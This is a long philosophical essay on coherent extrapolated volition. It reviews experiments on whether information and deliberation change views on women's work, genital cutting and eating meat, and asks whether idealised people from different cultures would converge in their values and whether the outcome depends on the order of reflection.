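These experiments are a good test of the part of a preference that depends on what other people think, because the men were given information about others' opinions and no argument about women's work. The information changed how risky it seemed to act on a view that most of the men already held. An AI that read their minds would find broad agreement where the men saw a conflict, without having to improve anyone's values. The same correction could strengthen a custom, though, if people privately supported it more than their neighbours realised.

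Later surveys also find that people misjudge each other's views, but they give a more mixed picture of what people themselves want. Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (2023), found that most men and most women in all 60 countries surveyed supported women's freedom to work outside the home, and that people commonly underestimated this support. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, which uses a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely repeats the earlier Saudi result, but the pattern was markedly different for questions about how a mother's job affects her family. People may agree that women should be allowed to work and still disagree about whether a particular mother should.

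In a more recent experiment in India, reported in *Coupling Labor Supply Decisions*, Lowe and McKelway (2025) gave either a husband or a wife a ticket that let the wife enrol in a weaving job. Some of the other spouses heard nothing about the ticket, some learned of it, and some learned of it and discussed it with the ticket-holder. Academic and local experts predicted that information and discussion would raise enrolment, but information made no difference and discussion cut enrolment by half.

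Lowe and McKelway studied how couples decide, so their result does not show that anyone came to think worse of women's work. But it fits poorly with the idea that discussion frees people from a restrictive custom. A conversation between spouses can change minds, but it can also give the more reluctant spouse a chance to object. If the AI modelled such a couple growing up farther together, the result could depend on whether the model included the power one spouse has over the other.

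### Arguments about cutting, equality and meat

Some beliefs about a practice survive because nobody is in a position to test them. Mackie calls these belief traps. He cites interviews with 50 women in Sierra Leone who had had sex before their genital cutting. All of them reported less satisfaction afterwards, but none had connected this with the operation until the interviewer explained it. Another interviewer asked women in Sudan whether they urinated normally, and they said they did. When she asked how long it took, one woman answered, "Normal-about 15 minutes." Where every woman has been cut, women can notice the effects but have nothing to compare them with.

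Learning about the harm could therefore remove a reason for cutting, though a mother might keep her other reasons. In *Changing cultural attitudes towards female genital cutting*, Vogt, Mohmmed Zaid and colleagues (2016) tested several reasons by making four versions of a film about an extended family in Sudan. One version does not mention cutting. According to The Conversation's *In Sudan, movies made by researchers change the way people see female genital cutting*, the other three add 27 minutes in which the relatives argue about it. In one, some relatives think a girl needs cutting for her moral development and others worry about her health. In another, they disagree over whether cut or uncut daughters will find good husbands. The last includes both arguments.

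The researchers randomly assigned films to 189 people in five communities, then repeated the experiment with 7,729 people in 122 communities (IBTimes UK, *How movies can change the fight against female genital mutilation*). They measured attitudes with an implicit association test. According to Maine Public's *What If 'Days Of Our Lives' Had A Female Genital Mutilation Subplot?* (2016), 73% of viewers who saw an argument about cutting had relatively positive feelings about uncut girls, compared with 35% of those who saw the film without one.

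That is a surprising effect for 27 minutes of family drama, but most of it did not last. All three films improved attitudes at first, but only the combined film still had an effect after a week, according to the University of Zurich's *Genital Female Cutting*. This result fits the idea that a preference held for several reasons stays changed only if all of those reasons weaken together, but one film outlasting two others is weak evidence for it. Associating uncut girls with pleasant words is also different from deciding whether to cut one's own daughter. In the earlier Gezira study, communities with more positive scores for uncut girls did have lower cutting rates, so the test measures something relevant, but Vogt and colleagues did not follow families after the films to see whether they cut fewer girls.

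Longer exposure seems to produce a more durable change. Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran, in *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes* (2022), evaluated a programme in Indian secondary schools in which pupils discussed equality between the sexes over two years. Fiala, Fleisje and Reiremo re-examined that study in *Replication* (2023) and give the original's preferred estimates as a shift towards equality of 0.18 standard deviations in attitudes and 0.20 in the behaviour that pupils reported. Dhar and colleagues found that the change in attitudes was still there two years after the lessons stopped, and they describe it as equivalent to converting about 16% of regressive attitudes. Most regressive attitudes therefore remained after two years of discussion, and pupils may have exaggerated how much they had changed, because they had learned what their teachers hoped to hear.

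The study closest to a philosopher's idea of reflection concerns the ethics of eating meat. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either that topic or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article on its topic, could watch a video, and spent 50 minutes in a discussion led by a teaching assistant. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

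Students' survey answers may not match their behavior, so the researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were mostly meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. Ethicists had doubted that a class could have this effect, and Schwitzgebel had spent years collecting evidence that professional ethicists behave no better than other people.

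In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the same three researchers taught 730 students using an article by the philosopher James Rachels that argues for vegetarianism, and a discussion. Half the students also saw a film with footage of factory farms. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. The film made no detectable difference to this, so shock is unlikely to explain the whole change in opinion, though the teaching assistants' influence might explain part of it. Among the 113 students whose receipts the researchers could obtain, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42%, while a comparison group's share did not change.

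Facts about something other than animals can also change what people eat. Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante gave college students a single talk about the effects of meat on the climate and on health, and reported in 2023 that these students were still choosing less meat three years later. If the students already cared about the climate, the talk changed their beliefs about how to protect it without changing their values. Rachels also starts from a premise most readers accept, that it is wrong to cause suffering without a good enough reason, and argues that buying meat does so.

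Effects are much smaller across the wider literature. *Meaningfully Reducing Consumption of Meat and Animal Products Is an Unsolved Problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) pooled around 40 randomised studies with some 87,000 participants and found an average effect of about 0.07 standard deviations, which is close to zero. Many of the interventions were leaflets, menu changes or appeals to health, and few resembled a philosophy class, so this does not refute Schwitzgebel's results. But his students can't be taken as typical of how people respond to information about meat.

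### Assemblies and discussion groups

The Irish Citizens' Assembly, which considered abortion, is the best-known case of ordinary people deliberating at length about a moral question that divided their country. In 1983 Irish voters had amended the constitution to give the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, which ruled out almost all abortions. A judge chaired the Assembly, and the other 99 members were citizens whom a polling company recruited to match the population by age, sex, class and region. Over five weekends in 2016 and 2017, the members heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women who had faced the decision whether to have an abortion, and talked in small groups.

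At the end, 87% voted against keeping the amendment as it stood, and 64% thought abortion should be available for any reason, most of them with a time limit. Many politicians thought these views were far ahead of public opinion. A year later, on 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters voted to repeal the amendment.

The Assembly was not set up to measure whether deliberation changes minds, though people often cite it as proof that it does. It had no control group, and its published votes were taken at the end, with no matching vote at the beginning, so the members may have favoured reform when they arrived. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, roughly three-quarters of referendum voters said they had settled their view well before the campaign. The Assembly's result was close to the referendum's, which suggests that the members had not talked themselves into a position nobody else could share. But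 the results would be about as close if both groups had already held similar views.

Discussion can also drive people apart. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together about 60 residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. In small groups with others from their own city, participants discussed civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and a climate treaty, and they recorded their opinions privately before and after. The Boulder groups moved further left and the Colorado Springs groups further right. Opinions within each group also became more alike, which hid disagreements that had existed before the discussion.

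This does not have to be irrational. A group of liberals will mostly produce liberal arguments, and a person who responds reasonably to every argument she hears can become more extreme if most of those arguments favor one side. But people also want to be liked, and some may have been more willing to voice a view once they knew the others shared it. The experiment cannot separate these causes. An extrapolation that gives everyone all the arguments should remove the first cause, but the second might remain if people grow up together in their current communities.

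A larger event had the opposite result. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), assembled more than 500 voters from across the United States for a long weekend in 2019. The participants read balanced briefings, talked in mixed groups with moderators and put questions to experts. Compared with a control group, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals where they had been furthest apart, and disliked each other less. The proposals concerned issues such as immigration, taxes and health care, so it is less clear that similar deliberation would bring people together over a religious duty or the treatment of children. Together, the two events show that who takes part and what material they are given can determine whether discussion narrows or widens disagreement, and the phrase "farther together" specifies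 neither.

### From real people to extrapolated ones

These results don't establish that knowledge erodes harmful customs, partly because the participants learned so little. Schwitzgebel's students read an article and talked for 50 minutes, which is far from full information. A student who kept eating meat might have stopped after another week of thought, and one who stopped might have started again after reading a good reply to Rachels. So neither an observed change nor a failure to change shows that a person's view is stable under reflection.

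The material was also selected. Someone chose an article in favour of vegetarianism and designed lessons in favour of equality, presumably because they expected reflection to lead that way. Nobody ran the same class with the best available defence of eating meat and measured how much meat the students ate afterwards. The Sudanese films at least let characters speak on both sides, although the researchers made them in the hope of reducing cutting. Results like these can show that people change a preference after hearing certain considerations, but not what they would prefer after weighing all of them, which is what CEV is meant to determine.

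It also matters why people changed their views, since CEV is meant to count only valid arguments. A viewer in Sudan might have noticed a consideration she had overlooked, or she might have liked the actress who played the sceptical aunt, and either could produce the same score. Checking whether the change lasts helps a little, because the effect of a charming performance should fade sooner than that of a reason the viewer understood, but people forget good reasons too. A better test would be to tell participants exactly how the film or class had influenced them and ask whether they still held their new view. This is quite close to what "stable under reflection" means, but the film and meat experiments did not do it.

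Conformity is less of a problem in the Saudi case, which set out to study it. If a man had kept his wife from looking for work because he feared his neighbours' disapproval, he was responding to a relevant fact when he learned that they approved and let her look. But conformity is a poor reason to change one's mind about whether women ought to work, or whether God commands cutting. An AI that let modelled people influence one another without separating these two kinds of change would mistake conformity for moral growth.

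No study tried to make its participants better people by their own standards, either, although in Fred's case that step saved Steve. The meat studies suggest that this step might matter. More than half of the students in the follow-up said that factory-farmed meat was unethical, yet 42% of the larger purchases still included meat. Some of that meat may have been bought by students who disagreed, and some by students who thought it was wrong but bought it anyway because they were hungry. Giving the second group more self-control could change what they eat more than another article would, but no experiment lets us estimate by how much.

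The evidence that views change is strongest for preferences that depend on what other people think or do, at least when the person already doubts the custom. The Saudi experiments show such change with random assignment and real choices, and the end of footbinding is a plausible example on a far larger scale. Preferences based on beliefs about health, suffering or other consequences have also changed, though usually modestly and often briefly. Researchers have barely studied the parts of a preference that rest on religious conviction or loyalty to one's people. The Sudanese films combined religion and morality with health, so their effect cannot be attributed to any one of these. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr identify group identity as something that could block change, but they did not measure how it responds to argument.

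Nobody seems to have tested terminal preferences by finding people who want a practice for its own sake, showing them everything that might count against it and recording what they wanted afterwards. The closest evidence may come from the 65 men in Bursztyn and colleagues' Riyadh study who said that women should not be allowed to work outside the home. Learning that most of the other men disagreed appeared to make them more willing to sign up their wives, by about 11 points, but the group was too small to rule out chance. The researchers did not ask them again what they thought about women working, so even if the effect was real, the men may have changed only what they were prepared to do.

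## Would idealised people from different cultures agree?

The AI would extrapolate the wishes of both the mother who wants her daughter cut and mothers elsewhere who are horrified by the idea. CEV acts only on wishes that cohere. If these women still wanted opposite things after extrapolation, the AI would have no common wish about cutting to act on, even if it predicted each woman's wishes perfectly. Philosophers use the term "convergence" for cases where people who start with different moral views come to agree under ideal conditions. Most of them care about convergence because they want to know whether morality is objective. CEV requires less agreement, since people only have to want the same thing done. A Muslim and an atheist could both want the cutting to stop without ever agreeing about why.

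In another respect, CEV needs more agreement than some moral realists do. Moral realists believe that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, and such facts could exist even if not everyone found them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* quote one realist, Russ Shafer-Landau, who holds that disagreement doesn't threaten any kind of realism. This defence isn't available to CEV, because it is based only on people's wishes.

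### Reasons to expect agreement

Yudkowsky says that CEV doesn't force people's wishes to cohere, but he expects a good deal of agreement because he thinks each kind of improvement would remove a cause of disagreement, such as mistakes of fact or impulses that people wish they didn't have. Suppose two neighbours disagree about punishing a man for blasphemy. If one of them wants him punished because she thinks God will otherwise send a drought, learning what causes droughts could end the disagreement. If her real reason is that he once cheated her brother, she may wish she didn't want revenge, and her idealised self might drop that desire, as Fred's might drop his plan to kill Steve.

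Yudkowsky also argues that mutual hatreds cancel out when people's wishes are added together. His examples are Israelis and Palestinians, Belfast's Catholics and Protestants, and India and Pakistan. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes add up, like the photons in a laser. This could work even if few people are as loving as Gandhi. If everybody hates a different enemy and has a little goodwill towards all, only the goodwill accumulates across the species.

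The argument from goodwill works well for feuds but less well for customs. A mother who wants her daughter's genitals cut and a mother who would never allow it both love their daughters. A man who wants to punish blasphemers may sincerely believe he is saving their souls. Goodwill towards everyone means caring about the girl's good and the blasphemer's, but these people disagree about what that good is.

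Yudkowsky thinks most people have some wish to be better, and that this looks culturally universal, but he calls his intuition about it "worthless reasoning". Even if extrapolated people did agree, they might agree on something dreadful. He worries that only 20% of people may be nice, or would become nice when extrapolated. The other 80% might then agree to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it.

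People also tend to expect everyone else to converge on their own view. Yudkowsky's imagined al-Qaeda programmers worry that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they want the extrapolation to run far enough for everyone to accept Islam. A secular liberal who likes CEV presumably expects a different result, and they can't both be right.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith makes the more ambitious claim that fully rational people would all want the same things done in given circumstances. He thinks we have a reason to do something in given circumstances if we would want it done in those circumstances were we fully rational. Fully rational people have all the relevant true beliefs and no relevant false ones, and they deliberate well. Deliberating well includes making one's desires fit together, much as Rawls's method makes judgments fit together. A person looks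 for a general desire that would explain and justify her particular desires, and may give up the ones that don't fit.

Smith points out that moral argument often brings people to agree, even on issues such as slavery and women's rights, which once divided people as deeply as anything does now. He attributes much of the remaining disagreement to distorting factors like those that slow agreement in science, a strategy he shares with several other realists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021). He offers this as grounds for optimism, not proof. If fully rational people turned out not to converge, Smith would have to conclude that there are no reasons of the kind he describes.

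### An ideally coherent Caligula

In 1999 the American philosopher Allan Gibbard gave an example that is awkward for views like Smith's. He imagined an ideally coherent version of Caligula, a Roman emperor with a reputation for cruelty. This Caligula wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. He knows all the facts, makes no mistakes in reasoning and has no conflicting desires. Telling him that torture hurts would not change his mind, because he tortures people in order to hurt them.

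Sharon Street, another American philosopher, argues in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that this Caligula is possible. She holds that what people have reason to do depends on what they value, and she accepts that he would have reason to torture. She thinks this sounds absurd mainly because we don't imagine him in enough detail. We picture an unusually nasty human being whose cruelty would get in the way of other things he wants, such as friends, admiration or a quiet evening. Someone with no such desires would be more like an alien. We could still hate what he does and try to stop him, but we couldn't show him that he had made a mistake by his own standards.

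Smith can answer that Caligula isn't fully rational, because fully rational people would share the rest of our concerns. But this assumes the convergence that the example calls into question. Smith would need to find an error in Caligula's reasoning other than his failure to agree with us, and it is hard to see what that error would be.

Caligula is less of a problem for CEV, which can work even if a few people never agree with the rest. But the example does show that knowledge and consistency alone are not enough to produce agreement. If idealised humans agree about a practice, it will be partly because they already had something in common. Whether people from different cultures have enough in common is largely an empirical question, and several philosophers have looked for a real disagreement that factual ignorance cannot explain.

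### The Hopi and the birds

Richard Brandt was one of them, long before he proposed his therapy for desires. He found that anthropologists' reports of moral differences seldom showed how far those differences came from different beliefs about other matters, such as religion. He therefore did his own fieldwork among the Hopi, a Native American people of the Southwest, and published it in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes his best-known finding. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. One man told Brandt: "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this."

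Brandt tried hard to trace this to some belief about birds. His informants did not believe that animals are insensitive to pain or that the birds would be rewarded in an afterlife. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude" towards the same facts.

Michele Moody-Adams, an American philosopher, doubts that research like Brandt's could ever establish this. She argues that an act has a meaning specific to the culture in which people perform it, so we can't be certain that Brandt and his informants were judging the same thing. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, John Doris and his co-authors reply that if interviews are that unreliable, they can't show that cultures agree either. They think her doubt is excessive and that careful fieldwork can tell us a lot about how cultures differ. They seem right, because her objection would apply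 to almost any conversation with someone from another culture.

Brandt has a good case that adding facts would not have been enough to make the Hopi and white Americans agree about the birds, but extrapolation involves more than adding facts. He established that the Hopi believed birds feel pain, but his later therapy requires people to picture such things vividly, and nothing suggests that his informants had done this. The white Americans may not have done it either. Most of them ate animals, and they might have been the ones to change their minds if they had thought hard about why a bird on a string upset them but eating chicken did not.

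Differences in circumstances can also look like differences in values. The article on moral disagreement gives the example of polygamy, which people in one society may accept and people in another condemn. Each group may only be judging what suits its own conditions, and both may share a more basic principle that gives different answers in the two places. If so, they don't really disagree. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an online post, is more sceptical. It argues that a forager who wants to become chief might have been a vegetarian mathematician if he had grown up elsewhere, so there is nothing he "really" wants. One commenter replied that this only makes the answer more complicated, because we can still ask which principles people would want to follow in each set of circumstances.

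That reply also suggests a test: asking both the Hopi father and the Chicago father what children may do to a bird in a Hopi village and in Chicago. If they give the same pair of answers, circumstances explain the difference between their rules. If each applies his own rule in both places, they really disagree. The marriage market is an obvious candidate for a circumstance that explains different views on cutting, but it isn't obvious what circumstances could explain different views on the treatment of birds.

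### Insults and honour

Doris and Alexandra Plakias built a newer case in 2008 on work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who studied violence among white men in the American South. Nisbett and Cohen say that the South has a culture of honour, in which a man must answer an insult, with violence if necessary, or people will think him weak. They trace it to settlers from remote parts of Britain who lived by herding. Herds are much easier to steal than crops, and where there was no effective law, a man protected his animals by being known to retaliate. The attitude seems to have persisted even though herding has mostly gone from the South and the region now has police.

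According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, white southern men are more likely than other white men to be involved in killings that grow out of arguments, but not in killings during robberies. The encyclopedia also cites surveys in which white southerners were more likely to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts, and to say that a man who failed to respond violently was "not much of a man".

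In one experiment, Nisbett and Cohen wrote to hundreds of employers as an invented 27-year-old jobseeker from Michigan with a criminal conviction. In some letters, he had killed a man in a fight after the man announced in a bar that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to step outside. In others, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were warmer than northern ones towards the killer, but not towards the thief. One southern employer told the killer that "anyone could probably be in the situation you were in" and invited him to drop by.

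In another experiment, white male students at the University of Michigan gave saliva samples, supposedly for a study of blood sugar. As each man in one group walked down a narrow corridor, an actor bumped into him and called him an asshole. The stress hormone cortisol rose by about 85% in insulted southerners and about 40% in southerners who were not insulted. In northerners, it rose by about 35% in those who were insulted and 40% in those who were not. Testosterone rose by about 14% in insulted southerners and by only 4% or 5% in everyone else.

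Doris and his co-authors tentatively conclude that this disagreement could survive ideal conditions, after considering the usual reasons to think it wouldn't. Southerners aren't just making exceptions for themselves, since the employers sympathised with a stranger. Both regions know what an insult is, so it is hard to say which fact one side has missed. There is also no sign that southerners reason worse than northerners. A southerner who fully considered the violence that honour causes might give it up, but he might also decide that honour was worth the violence, and a northerner who understood honour better might come to admire it.

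Not all of this evidence is about moral judgment. The philosopher Ben Fraser and the psychologist Marc Hauser objected that people in the two regions may differ only in how strongly they disapprove of violence after an insult, and the philosopher Brian Leiter made a similar criticism. An employer can forgive a killing he thinks was wrong. The hormone results are even weaker evidence of moral judgment. A man whose cortisol rises sharply when a stranger insults him may wish he were calmer, as Fred wished he hated nobody, or he may admire men who won't let an insult pass.

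A southerner who does admire them might change his mind after learning where his attitude came from. If honour began as a way of protecting cattle, he could drop it as he would any precaution he no longer needed. Or he might not care how it began. People often come to value for its own sake something their ancestors valued as a means, and learning the history doesn't show that they are wrong to do so.

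Fraser and Hauser prefer a different example, which Doris and his co-authors also find convincing. Hauser and Linda Abarbanell found that rural Mayan people in Chiapas, Mexico, did not judge causing a harm to be worse than failing to prevent the same harm. Mayans in a nearby town and Western internet users thought causing the harm was much worse. This difference could affect many practices. If failing to secure a daughter's future is as bad as injuring her, a mother who believes that an uncut girl will never marry has a stronger argument for cutting. But the townspeople were also Mayan and lived nearby, so the difference may depend on the kind of community people live in, which growing up farther together might change.

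### First reactions and second thoughts

A more general problem with using such studies as evidence about idealised people is that, as Fitzpatrick (2014) argues in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, they mostly record first reactions. He relies on a theory by Chandra Sripada and Doris's collaborator Stephen Stich, according to which children absorb their group's rules automatically, often without anybody stating them, and then judge violations quickly and with feeling. Many people cannot explain these judgments when asked. Reflective equilibrium starts from judgments like these, so we cannot infer from a difference between two cultures' judgments whether the method would lead them to agree.

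Fitzpatrick makes the same point about an experiment by Doris's group in which officials must decide whether to frame an innocent man for murder to stop a mob from rioting and killing many people. American students tended to call framing him wrong and Chinese students tended to call it right, although their answers to factual questions about the suffering involved did not differ significantly. But the Chinese students also blamed the mob for what happened to the man. Fitzpatrick thinks this suggests that both groups cared about the man's liberty and about peace in the town, but weighed them differently.

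He limits his claim, because if the studies don't test what people would think after reflection, they can't show that people would agree after it either. His argument leaves convergence about as uncertain as it was before the fieldwork. It also does little to address the concern that people may share values but weigh them differently. If idealised people all valued liberty and harmony but never agreed how much of one to give up for the other, CEV could still lack an answer about the innocent man.

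Most people seldom reflect on their moral views, but moral philosophers do so for a living. Leiter points out that they have training and plenty of time, know one another's arguments, and still disagree. The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was too early to draw conclusions from this, because people had worked on ethics without religious constraints for only a short time. Disagreement about theory matters less for CEV as long as philosophers would want the same things done. A follower of Kant and a utilitarian, who judges actions by how much good they do, give different accounts of why slavery is wrong, but neither wants to bring it back. They may well disagree about whether to eat animals.

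### Forty years of surveys

In *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev used surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries to show that values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022. Values diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries became more alike, so the divergence was between regions. This happened while people everywhere were becoming better educated and hearing more about one another, which we might hope would make their values converge.

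This counts against the idea that trade, schooling and television would be enough to unite the world's values. It is weaker evidence about CEV, because the people surveyed had not been idealised. They had lived through forty years of elections, wars, religious revivals and economic growth, and surveys cannot measure how much of the change in their views came from good arguments.

A widening gap can also be a stage on the way to agreement. If tolerance of some practice rises from 20% to 70% in one country and from 15% to 30% in another, the gap grows from 5 points to 40, but both countries have moved in the same direction. The second may catch up later or stop at 30%, and we can't tell which from the size of the gap.

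Convergence in the surveys would not have settled the matter either. As Fitzpatrick notes, globalisation could reduce moral diversity simply because one culture came to dominate the others.

### Planning for disagreement

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that we should stop expecting agreement. They name CEV as an example of thinking that rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would all end up with the same beliefs and values. They compare this axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which geometers can replace with a different one and still have a consistent geometry. They instead treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together, pointing out that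 courts and parliaments already let people who disagree deeply share a country. Their approach develops a 2024 paper in which Joel Leibo and others explained social life by shared norms of what is appropriate in a given setting.

Yudkowsky hopes that extrapolated people would agree enough for CEV to act on, which is a much weaker assumption than that they would all share one morality. He thinks it "quite unlikely" that there is one grand theory of morality for everyone to discover, and he allows that humanity may want nothing coherent. Extrapolated people might even agree on a patchwork of communities with different customs, although anyone who thinks one of those customs injures children would find that hard to accept.

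Leibo and colleagues have a deeper objection, however, because they don't assume convergence even about what we ordinarily call facts. They think culture shapes the norms for good evidence as much as it shapes any other norms. If they are right, "if we knew more" is not a neutral instruction. An AI that added medical findings to the mother's mind, but not the teachings of her elders, would already have taken a side. The objection seems too strong for questions like whether cutting causes bleeding, which people in any culture can check. It is more troubling for claims about God or ancestors, where people disagree about what would count as checking.

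Research suggests that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Some of this research is about people who use new information to defend what they already believe. This is a good reason to doubt that facts alone would lead people from different cultures to agree. But many people would wish to lose this habit, and CEV takes such wishes into account.

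William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similarly doubtful view by another route in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They ask whether most people would come to hold the correct moral view and also be motivated to act on it, and they think this unlikely. Much of the agreement we see now may exist because people with different ultimate aims need the same things to pursue them, such as health, wealth and peace. Once technology provides those, people can pursue their ultimate aims directly, and these may be further apart than anyone realised. If there is no moral truth independent of people's attitudes, there is also less reason to expect that reflection would lead everybody to the same place. And if there is such a truth, some people might recognise it and not care. (MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in bargains between people who still disagree.)

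CEV doesn't depend on all of this, because it requires only that people's wishes be compatible, not that they converge on a correct view. But the point about shared means also applies to contested practices. Neighbours who now agree about genital cutting for different reasons could disagree once girls no longer needed it to marry.

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the most bitter public disputes, using a definition that David Lyreskog and others proposed in 2025. In a radical moral disagreement, people hold incompatible views about a decision they must make together, and dialogue does not resolve the conflict even under favourable conditions. People feel strongly and tie their views to their identity, positions grow more extreme, and each side may try to silence the other. The dispute disrupts communities,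 and the parties don't trust the same evidence. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues think it is unrealistic, and often inappropriate, to expect people to compromise, because opposing positions can each rest on a coherent moral outlook. Their prototype chatbot argues against its users to help them understand their own values, without trying to bring them to agreement.

Philosophers usually call a disagreement radical if it would persist in ideal circumstances, even if people conduct it politely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article uses the word this way. The bitterness of a dispute is a poor guide to whether CEV could resolve it. A furious dispute over abortion might soften if nobody felt personally threatened by the other side. Idealised people might permanently disagree about the Hopi's treatment of birds, even though nobody in the village objected to it.

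### Lasting or unfinished?

A disagreement is unfinished if more knowledge, thought or experience would end it, and lasting otherwise. Suppose the mother disagrees with a doctor who thinks nobody should ever cut a child. To find out which kind of disagreement this is, we would first check whether they still disagree about any facts, including what God commands. We would then ask each of them about cutting in the other's village, in case they are only judging different circumstances.

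If they still disagree, we would want each of them to understand the other's view. The doctor would have to grasp what it means to a woman to belong to her people, and the mother would have to imagine being a girl who never agreed to the practice. Each would also have to learn where her own conviction came from, whether from a grandmother or a medical school, and decide whether she still endorsed it. Then we would give them more time and more arguments. If they moved a little closer with every round, they might still come to agree, however far apart they were. If many rounds of new arguments and experiences didn't change their views, the disagreement would probably last.

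No real disagreement has passed all these tests. Brandt checked carefully for differences of fact but for nothing else, and the honour studies checked less than he did. The deliberation studies gave people more to think about, but they lasted only a few weekends, or a couple of years at most.

We also can't be sure that a disagreement will last, since somebody may think of a new argument tomorrow. A believer in convergence can therefore explain away any example by saying that the parties haven't reflected enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article calls confident estimates premature, partly because philosophers don't agree on what counts as a shortcoming. Some would treat the doctor's horror at cutting as a distortion, while others would say it helps her see what is wrong with cutting. If failing to agree itself counts as a shortcoming, convergence is true by definition, and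 we learn nothing from it about the mother and the doctor.

The AI has to stop extrapolating at some point. Yudkowsky suggests that it might extrapolate far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to cohere, as long as these don't conflict with vetoes from their more distant selves, and report failure if no such point exists. He would keep this search small so that the AI couldn't keep trying versions until one happened to produce agreement. The AI could still stop too soon. The mother and the doctor might agree after fifty years of modelled reflection and disagree again after a hundred, so the AI would need to check that an agreement lasts before acting on it.

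## Does the result depend on where reflection starts and how it proceeds?

An agreement could last and still depend on how people reached it. Reflection is path-dependent if its result varies with its starting point or with the order in which people encounter facts, arguments and experiences. If people's views on contested practices are path-dependent, the AI could extrapolate the same person twice, with the same facts and ideals, and find that he supports a practice one time and opposes it the other.

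### Isaac and the blasphemy law

Isaac is devout and thinks blasphemers should go to prison. He believes that scripture demands it and that mockery of God weakens other people's faith. But he has doubts, because a neighbour went to prison for a joke. He thinks a better version of himself would be more devout, trust scripture more than his own doubts, and not let clever unbelievers unsettle him.

Suppose he is wrong about some facts: a ruler who wanted to silence his rivals added the passage about blasphemy centuries after the rest of the text, people mostly use the law to settle grudges, and faith is just as strong in countries without such a law.

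If the AI adds these facts first, Isaac considers them with his present doubts and concludes that God never asked anyone to punish his neighbour. The AI then makes him more like his ideal, so he becomes more devout. But since he no longer thinks the law is God's, his devotion leads him to oppose it, because he now thinks it a sin to imprison people in God's name.

If the AI starts with his ideal, Isaac first loses his doubts about the neighbour. When he then hears about the ruler and the forged passage, it sounds to him like what unbelievers would say. He may grant that people abuse the law, and he may ask for more careful judges, but he ends up supporting the law more firmly than he did at the start.

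Write $x$ for Isaac as he is now, $F$ for adding facts and $C$ for making a person more like his own ideal. The order makes no difference only if

$$C(F(x)) = F(C(x))$$

This probably holds for someone who has only guessed the wrong box. It fails for Isaac because each step affects the other. The facts change what he thinks devotion requires, but his devotion also affects which facts he will accept.

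One might object that the second Isaac hasn't learned the facts, because he heard them but refused to believe them. According to a comment under Stuart Armstrong's online post *CEV*, apparently by Yudkowsky, the AI shouldn't imagine telling a Christian fundamentalist that God doesn't exist and then model him screaming that it is wrong. It should model what he would choose if he shared the AI's expectations about what will happen. The second Isaac would then believe that the passage was a forgery, even if he didn't want to.

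That removes some, but perhaps not all, of the difference between the two orders. As he became more devout, the second Isaac may have come to revere the law because his people have kept it for centuries, whoever wrote it. The first Isaac never acquired that reverence, because he had stopped counting the law as part of his religion before he grew more devout.

The same comment puts this loading of the AI's knowledge among the earliest operations, which suggests that facts come first. There is a good case for this order, since a person's ideals can rest on mistakes. But Isaac could reply that a proud man misreads evidence, so he needs humility before he is fit to weigh it. Most of us accept similar advice in other cases, for example that a man who hates immigrants might do well to overcome his hatred before he studies the crime statistics.

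### Which procedure, and who says so?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that this sort of problem affects any view on which what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. He compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written in the instruction "maximise paperclips". We could learn what Clippy wants by reading that instruction, without idealising Clippy, and if we made it far cleverer we could check that it still wanted paperclips. People have no such instruction, only a mix of desires, habits and beliefs that idealisation is supposed to turn into values. We therefore can't test a procedure by asking whether it preserves a person's values, since on this view those values are whatever the procedure produces.

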